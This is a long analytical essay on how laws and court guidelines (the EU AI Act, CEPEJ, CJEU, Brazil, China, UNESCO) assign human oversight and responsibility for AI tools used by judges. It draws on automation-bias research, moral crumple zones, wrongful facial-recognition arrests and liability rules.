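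A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves something a person has already completed, according to the text of Article 6(3) on the Mishcon de Reya site. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not cover a tool that scores defendants.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page applies these rules to individual court tools. Software that drafts the reasoning or outcome of a judgment is high-risk, even for small claims. So is a tool that reads the facts of a case, finds precedents and suggests how they apply. When a system for repetitive cases extracts facts, finds similar judgments and proposes text for the decision, the Commission assesses it as a whole, although fact extraction alone could qualify for an exemption.

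Transcription, timelines of the evidence and the assignment of cases by workload are not high-risk. A case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises published decisions is not high-risk either, because the Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts incoming claims by type is also exempt. It loses the exemption if it recommends whether the court should admit a claim, even if court staff review the recommendation later.

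In these examples, a tool's classification depends on how close it comes to the decision, not on how easily a judge can check it. The drafting tool is high-risk even though its citations are easy to verify, while a judge can hardly notice what the exempt search tool missed. The Commission also exempts transcription, although it acknowledges that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. There are good reasons to be strict with a tool that proposes outcomes, but a court that relied on the Act alone would have no control threshold for searching.

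A provider cannot take a listed system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring someone to review its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain that classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. Human involvement may, however, help a provider show that a task is merely preparatory.

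Brazil relaxes its safeguards for AI-assisted drafting because it expects a judge to review the work, whereas the EU treats the expected review as one of the safeguards. An annex to Brazil's resolution classifies text that helps a judge write a ruling as low-risk, on condition that the judge supervises the work and produces the final version. This spares courts a good deal of paperwork, but the review it relies on may not happen.

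### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
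- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 14 lists five abilities, so a judge who has them all but never uses them does not violate it. Oversight in this sense is a corrective role, separate from the judge's necessary part in making the order. The Act is therefore closer to the CEPEJ charter's "under user control" than its length suggests, although the Act is binding and puts the duty on the provider instead of the judge.

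Only one paragraph of Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. No similar minimum applies to tools that assist judges. Lawmakers can evidently set a numerical minimum, though this one does not measure how carefully the reviewers check the match.

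Article 26 applies to the deployer, which would usually be the court or the ministry. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. They can organise their own staff and resources to do this. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people about AI-assisted decisions that affect them.

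For the bail hearing, Article 26 would be more useful than Article 14. The court would have to make sure the judge knows what the score leaves out, including the reasons for a missed court date. "Support" could plausibly include time, so a judge with eight minutes per case might argue that the court had not provided enough support. But the Act does not define "support", and the court could answer that it had offered a training course and a telephone helpline.

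Awareness of automation bias is especially difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but has no influence over how many cases the court schedules. Judges who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it, and an inspector who interviewed them could confirm only their awareness.

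If a provider or deployer breaks these rules, national authorities can impose penalties. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and the authorities may not interfere with judicial work. The Act does not invalidate a judgment reached with a non-compliant tool. Whether the defendant gets a new hearing depends on the ordinary rules of appeal.

### The start date of December 2027

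The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those for courts. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same date and records the Council's final approval on 29 June. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

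Many court tools will have longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules start only has to comply if its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that this grace period covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. A court could therefore install a drafting tool in 2029 and not have to meet the oversight rules until August 2030, as long as the provider had launched the same model before December 2027 and left its design unchanged.

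The grace period might also cover an older tool such as RisCanvi, if the tool's fairly simple formula counts as AI under the Act. Recalibrating the tool could end the grace period early if that amounted to a significant change in design. A prison service therefore has a reason to postpone the kind of improvement its auditors recommend.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Providers and deployers also have a duty concerning AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. They used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but the 2026 regulation weakened this duty. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, and the law expressly does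 not require them to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

Until December 2027, the Act sets no minimum for what a judge must understand about an AI tool. The CJEU's 2026 charter, however, commits the court to comply with the whole Act as far as practically possible without waiting for the official dates.

### Rules that make the judge responsible

Guidance for courts tends to specify who is responsible much more firmly than how that person is to gain control. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced it becomes. AI results serve only as a reference, and judges bear ultimate responsibility for their decisions. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

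The same opinion encourages courts to improve software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern, as part of court management. A judge who is free to reject an AI's suggested sentence may still hesitate to do so if it would trigger an alert.

CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, adopted in December 2025, offer more protection against this kind of pressure. AI output is never binding, and judges may opt out of receiving suggestions. Unlike Spanish police officers who use VioGén, judges do not have to give specific reasons for departing from a suggestion. CEPEJ also warns against designing models to be as persuasive as possible.

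CEPEJ's rule would prevent a court from requiring judges to explain why they depart from a tool, which is a drawback for any control threshold that depends on those explanations. Judges must still give the ordinary reasons for their decision, and these may reveal enough in a contested case. *Loomis* suggests asking judges instead for independent reasons when they follow the tool, which would at least make agreeing with it no easier than disagreeing.

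CEPEJ gives judges "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for their decisions, whatever technology they use. It says they should fully understand the limits of any generative system and thoroughly review all of its output before using it. They also need to verify that a summary faithfully matches the original. Taken literally, this means reading the original in full, which defeats the purpose of the summary.

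The guidelines also contain two tensions. CEPEJ wants procedural law to determine in advance when the system runs, so that judges need not activate it, but insists that using AI output must never be mandatory. Both are possible if the tool runs automatically and judges can switch it off, though a suggestion already on the screen is harder to ignore. In cases that may lead to detention, CEPEJ limits generative AI to technical support, but it later asks for readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty, which would be unnecessary if AI made no such recommendations.

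CEPEJ also recommends that court administrations introduce generative AI in phases, starting with administrative tasks, evaluate its effect on workload and be able to return to the old system. The state should pay for harm that the systems cause. The guidelines are not binding, and some courts already use tools other than the kind CEPEJ prefers, which are built for courts and under public control. In an October 2025 survey of CEPEJ's network, 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that courts used generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT.

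The CJEU's AI strategy of June 2023 described the benefits the court expected from AI and created a management board of judges and administrators. The ethics charter of January 2026 builds on that strategy by barring AI from decision-making and requiring users to check the accuracy and completeness of its output in each case. This check is a duty, whereas the 2018 CEPEJ charter provides only for the ability to review. The CJEU also commits to assigning responsibilities for developing, deploying and using each system. Its charter does not specify the consequences of skipping the check or how a skipped check would be detected.

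UNESCO published its final guidelines for courts in December 2025. In the August 2024 consultation draft, UNESCO (2024) called for "an appropriate level of human control" over all AI systems, without defining "appropriate". It assigned responsibility both to organisations that deploy AI and to individuals who use it, but left open the provider's liability for a defective system. In a survey cited in the draft, 44% of judges, lawyers and other legal staff used AI tools for work, but only 9% reported guidelines or training from their organisation.

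Naming the organisation as well as the individual is sensible, because judges control little of what happens before the output reaches them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* points out that they do not choose the developers whose systems they use. If a rule makes the judge solely responsible, litigants know whose decision to appeal, but the rule does not give the judge the knowledge or time that would make that responsibility fair.

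### How the texts compare

The table shows what each text asks of the human and where its main emphasis lies.

| Text | What the human must do or be able to do | Who answers | If the condition is not met | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, and law enforcement directive, Article 11 | Take a real part in the decision | The organisation that controls the data | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | Presence |
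| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved | The organisation that controls the data | Extra safeguards apply, and some decisions are unlawful | Presence |
| *State v. Loomis* | Give reasons independent of the score | The judge, through appeal | A higher court can set the sentence aside | Presence, with reasons |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Provider and deployer | Penalties under national law, once the duties apply | Ability to intervene |
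| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Be able to review and change the result | The judge, for the decision | The court may not use the tool | Ability to intervene |
| China's 2022 opinion | Make the decision, with AI as a reference | The judge | No separate sanction | Declared responsibility |
| CEPEJ guidelines of 2025 | Review all output thoroughly | The judge, with the state paying for harm | Not binding | Declared responsibility |
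| CJEU charter of 2026 | Check output in each case | The individual user | No stated consequence | Declared responsibility |
| UNESCO draft of 2024 | Keep an appropriate level of control | Organisations and individuals | Not binding | Declared responsibility |

Most of these rules address either control or responsibility, but not both. The AI Act requires someone other than the judge to provide training, authority and support, but does not settle who is responsible for a bad judgment. The three European and Chinese texts that declare the judge or user responsible largely leave it to good practice to ensure that person has enough control. Brazil comes closest to combining the two, since it makes judges fully responsible for their decisions and prohibits tools that they could not review. Its courts must also automatically record when generative AI helped to draft a ruling, although the judge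 can choose whether to mention it in the text. But a judge who signs everything within seconds would still satisfy the ban if the tool allowed a review.

### The right to a human judge

The right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a much older rule, may offer litigants more. Górski's *Why a Human Court?* (2023) examines whether a court without a human judge could comply with it. He does not see independence as the main obstacle. Although critics fear that whoever writes the program or selects its data would influence the judgments, upbringing, prejudice and legal databases also influence human judges. Experts can at least inspect a data set, which nobody can do with a judge's mind.

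Górski thinks the obstacle is fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, it criticised the national courts for not trying to analyse an issue the applicant had raised. Górski doubts that AI can meet this standard, for three reasons. Judges have to interpret the law in the light of changing social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration people accept in public criticism. They have to weigh evidence whose connections differ from case to case. And they sometimes have to respond when other branches of government fail, which requires political sensitivity.

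Górski limits these claims to what AI could do in 2023. Language models have since become far better at working through long, complicated files, so the point about evidence is weaker now. He also concedes that many humans cannot assess evidence properly. If the right to a human judge rested only on ability, it would end once machines did the job better.

CEPEJ argues that humans should decide whether laws comply with a constitution, even if AI becomes capable of doing so, because these decisions affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. One could extend this argument to criminal punishment, which a community imposes on one of its members. It is harder to extend to a dispute over an unpaid invoice, and Górski's argument is also weakest for such simple cases. CEPEJ nevertheless calls for meaningful access to a human judge and rules out the total automation of judicial decisions.

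The duty of proper examination also applies to courts with human judges, which makes it more useful than a right to a human presence. If the bail judge signs the order and ignores the hospital letter, it could be enough for the man's lawyer to show that the judge failed to examine an important argument. The lawyer would not have to prove automation bias, measure the judge's reliance on the score or show that the court had neglected its training duties. Article 5 of the Convention, on the right to liberty, provides similar protection in detention cases.

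As a minimum, this duty has two advantages over most of the rules in the table. It concerns what the court actually did rather than what the judge could have done, and the person with the strongest interest in enforcing it can invoke it. Górski notes that the duty to examine a case carefully is separate from the duty to give reasons. But compliance is hard to prove, because a higher court has little except the written reasons to judge by, and a drafting tool can produce those for a judge who has read none of the arguments.

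## Whether control is enough to make someone responsible

Many of the rules that make judges responsible for AI-assisted decisions are based on the assumption that a judge who can reject a tool's output can fairly answer for accepting it. That assumption comes from the third premise, that people can fairly answer only for what they sufficiently controlled. It needs testing because someone may control a decision without deserving blame for it, and may also rightly have to pay for harm they did not control.

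### Power without knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they controlled it and either knew what they were doing or could have found out. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has complete control of the syringe, but few people would blame the nurse.

The judge in the invented bail hearing had full power to release the man, but to use it well the judge had to know that the score counted a court date the man had missed while in hospital. If the man's lawyer handed over the hospital letter, the judge knew this. If there was no letter but a training course had explained that the tool ignores the reasons for absences, the judge could have asked about them. If the court offered no training and the screen showed only a score of 7, the judge was in much the same position as the nurse.

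A judge who skipped the training on an AI tool has a poor excuse for not knowing its weaknesses. Lack of time is a better excuse, provided the judge did not cause it. A judge with eight minutes for a case may know that the tool has weaknesses but be unable to find out whether one of them affects the defendant.

Giving people the knowledge they need is also hard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed studies of what policies expect of human overseers. In some, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better and even increased their trust in wrong recommendations. In another, people became worse at noticing a model's errors when they could see how it worked. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn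 knee ligaments on scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, according to Bauer (2026) in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

A specific warning, such as "this tool ignores hospital stays", may work better than a general explanation because the judge knows what to look for. Defenders of a minimum can also include knowledge in their definition of control, as the tracing condition does. This makes the third premise fairer, but fewer judges will count as having control, and someone else will have to answer for the errors that judges could not have recognised.

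### The person nearest to the failure

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator often gets blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish names this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone hides a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, by putting the blame on the wrong person or on one person out of many.

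One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

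In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. American news reports again focused on the crew.

Elish traces part of the problem to regulation. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the autopilot does this and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can officially have failed. CEPEJ's rule that judges are exclusively responsible could have a similar effect in courts.

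In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell mainly on its manufacturer. The screen showed that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, and technicians could learn otherwise only from patients who felt pain. A judge who could have found an AI system's mistake with another hour's work is easier to blame than those technicians, which suggests that having a little control can be worse for the operator than having none.

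Elish writes about how the public and press, mainly in the United States, assign blame rather than about legal liability. The operators and pilots also made mistakes, so it was reasonable to hold them partly responsible.

Defenders of a minimum can reply that a demanding threshold is meant to prevent moral crumple zones, because a court could not make a judge responsible for a tool while withholding the time and information needed to check it. This is a good reply if someone verifies that judges have both. Otherwise, the threshold makes matters worse, because a certificate stating that judges have an hour to check each draft becomes evidence against a judge who had ten minutes, much as the autopilot's certification counts against the pilot.

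### Oversight as cover for a bad tool

Green argues that human oversight also protects the people who buy and sell flawed tools. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff review every result. Austria's employment service did roughly this with an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. It praised the tool's objectivity and precision, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

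After police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The chief called their investigative work "sloppy", yet he also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

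Green finds a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling that a risk score may not determine a sentence. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a decision. That argument is a little unfair to the court, since a score can prompt a judge to reread the file and find reasons that hold without it. But it shows how easily a promise of human discretion can replace a decision about whether the tool is good enough.

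Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Making the threshold a condition of use has much the same aim, particularly if the deployer has to prove that judges can meet it. Green's objection that excellent oversight could make an unjust tool harder to oppose would remain, because the tool's defenders could point to its low error rate. A threshold also does not determine whether courts should predict crime at all, so it has to be combined with separate bans such as Brazil's.

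Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, suspects that oversight sometimes serves mainly to make automation look legitimate. Koulu examined three EU policy documents on AI and found that people appeared in them only as abstractions. The documents relied on human oversight without explaining whether overseers could do the job, what expertise they needed or when they should intervene. Koulu warns that human decision-makers may become "rubber-stampers" and that the law may unfairly assign responsibility to whoever is closest to the system.

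The AI Act has since filled some of these gaps by listing what overseers must be able to do and requiring deployers to train them. Legitimacy also has a value of its own in court. A defendant who hears a judge explain a decision gets something a printout cannot provide, even if the judge found no error in the tool's output. But that value depends on the defendant believing that the judge considered the case, and it would be lost if the defendant learned that the judge approves whatever the tool produces.

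In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A trained system that advises on a decision usually has no such return path, so the phrase doesn't describe what the person does. Wilson and colleagues accept the phrase for systems that people correct while the systems are still learning.

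They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. This comparison sets a high standard, since a judge with a tool can do worse than the tool and still do better than a judge without one. But a court cannot assume that adding a judge to a good tool will improve decisions.

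Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. A precise threshold would answer the first question. It would name an action that an inspector can check, such as "a clerk opens every cited case before the judge signs", rather than say only that "a human remains in the loop".

### One detention with four possible causes

Angela Lipps of Tennessee was detained for about six months after police wrongly accused her of bank thefts in North Dakota. She is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that her complaint accuses police of treating an uncorroborated facial recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest. Lacsina reports in *Woman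 jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that bank records helped clear her and that police acknowledged errors in the investigation.

Admitting errors in an investigation does not explain why the software produced the match, who chose the software or how well the department had trained its staff. The bail hearing is easier to analyse because the cause can change while the outcome stays the same. In each version below, the man spends two months in jail because the score counted the day he was in hospital.

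In the first version, the vendor promises in its manual that the tool leaves out excused absences, but a programming error makes the tool count them. The judge reads the hospital letter and reasonably assumes that the score of 7 already allows for it. The vendor is responsible, although the judge had the power to release the man and had read the manual.

In the second case, the vendor states in its bid that the tool counts every absence. A corrected version would cost more, and the ministry buys the cheaper one without telling the courts about the difference. The ministry is mainly responsible because it knew of the flaw and could have refused the tool.

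The third version begins with the same purchase, but the ministry sends every court a warning to pass on to judges during training. The court's administration cancels the training to avoid losing a morning of hearings, so the judge never sees the warning. Most of the responsibility moves to the administration.

In the last version, the judge has attended the training, knows about the flaw and has the letter on the desk, but signs without reading it. The judge is responsible, and the vendor has a good defence because it honestly disclosed the flaw. If the court's administration scheduled a hearing every eight minutes, it also bears some responsibility for the haste.

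The score, the order and the signature are identical in all four versions. An inquiry could tell the versions apart only from the manual, the bid, the training records and the timetable, most of which belong to people with a reason to keep them private.

Several of these failures can occur together. Suppose the ministry bought the flawed version, the administration cancelled the training and the judge did not read the letter. Any one of the three could have prevented the detention, so each can blame the other two. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, cited by Elish, calls this "the problem of many hands". It is less of a problem if we do not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. The ministry's poor purchase does not make the judge's failure to read the letter more excusable. Compensation, however, does have to be divided, because the man should not receive it three times.

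Lupo found that the CEPEJ charter leaves open who is responsible for such failures. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform organisation, proposes that everyone who develops, buys or uses AI in the justice system have a duty to act responsibly. They would have to pause, redesign or stop a project that poses significant risks to human rights or the rule of law. Those who know more about the law, such as the Ministry of Justice, would have to set clear limits for technology companies with less legal experience. This shared duty suits a case with several causes, but each person may wait for someone else to stop the tool, so a court would still have to name who acts first.

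### Naming an office or a person

Responsibility can fall on an office, such as the ministry's IT unit, as well as on a named official. Koulu notes that the law already treats organisations as legal persons and that many official decisions result from their internal procedures.

The official who bought the bail tool may have retired before the tool caused a man to be wrongly detained, but the IT unit still has the files, the budget and the power to change it. If the unit were held responsible, the man would not need to find out which employee made the mistake, and the unit could not avoid his questions by blaming someone who has left.

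An office cannot feel guilt or lose its career, and any money it pays out comes from taxpayers. Its new head may know only what is in the files about the system's purchase. Employees may also take less care if only their unit will ever be named in a report. Holding an office responsible has less effect the larger the office is, and naming "the ministry" can be almost as vague as naming "the system".

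It makes sense to name both the office and the individuals involved, but for different purposes. The office can owe the explanation, repair and compensation, while individuals face discipline only for their own careless or dishonest conduct. Lipps has sued both the city of Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

When several offices share control, someone also has to decide which one is primarily responsible. Contini (2026) shows that technology choices by Italy's Ministry of Justice affect judges' access to legal information, the quality of their work and the conditions for the defence, even when the ministry presents the choices as administrative. Contini wants the ministry to share these decisions with the national bar council and the council that governs the judiciary. Both would bring knowledge that the ministry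 lacks. But if three bodies approve a tool together, each can later blame the other two, so one of them should remain answerable for the result.

### Who pays, and whether they had control

Courts hold defendants liable without blaming them much more readily than the third premise suggests. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been negligent. The claimant does not have to show in either case that the defendant could have prevented that particular harm.

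Judges, by contrast, often pay no damages for harm they did control. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. This immunity is meant to let judges decide cases without fear of being sued by the losing side, who can appeal instead. An American bail judge who blindly follows a score could therefore face criticism, reversal and perhaps discipline, but not damages.

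Police officers have weaker protection, because their qualified immunity fails if they violate a clearly established right. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing a detective over an arrest that followed a facial recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge considered it unconstitutional to arrest someone solely on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused the detective immunity at this stage. According to the complaint, the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

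That policy sets a simple control threshold by requiring officers to find other evidence before making an arrest. If the allegations are true, it gave Osorio a standard for judging the detective's conduct, as defenders of minimum human control would hope. It may also help the department argue that the detective alone was at fault, as Green would predict.

European law relies more on the state to compensate people. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of it an enforceable right to compensation, whether or not an official was to blame. In *Köbler* (2003), the CJEU held that a state must pay for harm caused when one of its highest courts manifestly breaches EU law, and stressed that this did not concern the judge's personal liability. In Italy, people generally sue the state over judicial errors, and the state can recover some of the money from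 the judge in serious cases.

In American federal civil rights cases, by contrast, a city does not have to pay merely because it employed the officer. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, which can include a deliberately indifferent failure to train staff. This rule comes fairly close to the third premise, and it can leave a victim without compensation if the officer is immune and the city's written policies look sound.

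Compensation should therefore not depend on whether anyone had enough control to be held responsible. The man in the bail hearing lost two months of his life whether or not the judge could have recognised the mistake. If a court had to find someone with sufficient control before paying him, he could go uncompensated because the system was too complex for anyone to have that control.

### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

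The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove a claim for harm involving AI, for example by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer finds that no replacement has been proposed.

The proposal's withdrawal probably changed little for people whom judges detain. It did not cover harm from a person's own assessment when the AI only supplied information or advice, because its drafters thought such harm could be traced to a human act in the ordinary way. The bail hearing would therefore have fallen outside the proposal, although the cause of harm there is hard to trace. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop.

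A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers software and requires companies to disclose evidence in some cases. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. It does not cover loss of liberty itself, so the man would have to show, for instance, that jail had damaged his health.

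### How large a penalty a vendor can promise

A ministry could try to fill this gap with a contract that requires a vendor to pay a penalty if its tool or service fails. Bauer (2026) models how large such penalties can be when a provider uses them to prove that it keeps capable people behind an AI product. The model does not cover fines, or sanctions against judges.

A client can't see whether a provider's experts could still do the work if the AI failed. A promise to pay heavily for failures can show which providers are capable, because the risk is worthwhile only for a provider that has such experts. This works only if the promised payment L is at least v/θ, where v is the value of the job and θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure. L must also not exceed either the amount the provider can afford or m × v, where m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

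Failures are harder to prove if the people who check the work use the same underlying AI model as the tool, because they may miss the same errors. Suppose clients could otherwise prove 85% of failures, and shared errors reduce this share by 30%. Then θ, the share they can prove, is 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, and a job worth €100,000 needs a promise of at least €100,000 / 0.595, or about €168,000.

Bauer treats m as something that courts and markets determine together, on three assumptions:

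1. Contracts set the penalty at the legal maximum. A court enforces it in full if it recognises the upkeep of human expertise as a legitimate interest, and otherwise allows only compensation for the loss.
2. A court recognises that interest only if, at the multiple people expect courts to enforce, such a promise really would distinguish capable providers from others.
3. Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure and how much the checkers and the tool share a model.

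The expected multiple m then changes according to m′ = 1 + λF(m), where F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise at multiple m would be informative, and λ is how far the law lets a penalty exceed the loss, as a multiple of that loss. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If people expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, few promises are informative, so courts see little to protect and the multiple falls to 1. If people expect more than that, it rises to 4. Other plausible settings put the tipping point between about 1.6 and 2.2.

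A temporary shock to insurance can lower expectations permanently. In January 2026, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI, which reduced what providers could afford to promise. In Bauer's main example, if providers can cover only 1.5 times the value of a job for three periods, expectations fall below the tipping point and don't recover when insurance returns. A one-period shock has no lasting effect.

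Software has checked the central part of the mathematics, but this does not show that courts behave as the model assumes. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, knows of no judgment that supports the second assumption and did not estimate the main parameters from contract data. Providers may also be able to avoid the limits on penalties by writing the payment into the price.

The model fits courts only in part. A vendor can make promises about its own experts, but it does not employ the judge or control the court's timetable. The greater difficulty is that errors in individual risk scores are so hard to prove that a ministry might prove only one in five. The vendor would then have to promise at least five times the value of the contract, more than the maximum of four times in Bauer's English example. Contract penalties would therefore protect a ministry least when it uses tools whose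 errors are hardest for a judge to detect.

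## How a minimum could be defined, measured and enforced

The argument's fourth premise is that courts can define sufficient control in advance and check whether it is present. To do this, a court has to decide what the minimum applies to, what to measure, how the minimum varies with the stakes, who verifies it and what happens when it is not met. These choices depend on each other because a court can enforce only what it can measure.

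### A tool, a task or a single decision

Approving a whole tool takes the least work, because the court's administration examines it once and every judge may then use it. This works for transcription software, which does one thing, but it works badly for a general language model, which judges can use for many different tasks.

Setting a minimum for each task solves this problem if the court can keep the tasks separate. In *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a feasibility study for CEPEJ, Quiniou (2020) proposed a "hermetic separation" of services with different purposes, such as a search engine and a decision aid. A certifier would inspect the databases behind each one. A court using a language model could offer separate functions for translating, summarising and drafting, each with its own log, and block open conversation. Some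 judges would find this annoying and might turn to a public chatbot instead.

A minimum for each decision comes closest to what litigants care about. The man in the invented bail hearing gains little from a certificate that judges in that court usually have enough time. But checking every decision is expensive. A reasonable compromise is to approve each task in advance and have the judge leave a short record in each case. An inspector would read that record only after a complaint or as part of a random sample.

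### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person merely rubber-stamps what a machine has decided. One example is the partly self-driving car, whose driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Another is the EU border guard, who has 12 seconds on average to assess a traveller and would find it hard to ignore an algorithm's tip. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising such cases:

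- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified the person is
- how much liability the person bears if the system fails
- how much support the person gets, including psychological support
- whether the person has to adapt to the system or the system serves the person
- whether the person has all the relevant information
- whether the person has the authority to change the decision and regularly does so.

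A court could assess most of these by checking its timetable, its training records and what the screen shows. The bail judge has full authority and good legal qualifications, but only eight minutes and no information about why the man missed his court date.

On the liability criterion, Wagner thinks that the more liability people bear, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps them involved to take the blame. By this test, CEPEJ's rule that judges have exclusive responsibility is a warning sign. However, surgeons bear heavy liability and have plenty of control, so liability should count against an arrangement only if the person also lacks time, information or authority.

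The last criterion should be corrected so that a court checks only whether judges have the authority to disagree with the machine, because an override rate does not show whether people were right to do so.

The criteria have a more serious gap when used as a checklist, because Wagner gives neither cut-offs nor weights. Less time makes quasi-automation more likely, but Wagner does not say how little time is too little. An inspector could use the criteria to rank two courtrooms but not to decide whether either passes.

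They also leave out pressure from the employer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* lists organisational protection as something reviewers need, along with expertise, time, evidence and authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A judge whose promotion depends on closing cases has less time than the timetable shows, so an inspector should also look at how the court appraises its judges.

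### What CEPEJ's indicators measure

Quiniou had to turn the charter's principle of user control into something a certifier could verify. The study lists a helpline, an intuitive interface, precise user guides, short tutorials on each function and user training. The summary table has the certifier check that these are present on the interface. Quiniou also suggests testing the support with "average" users to see whether it works.

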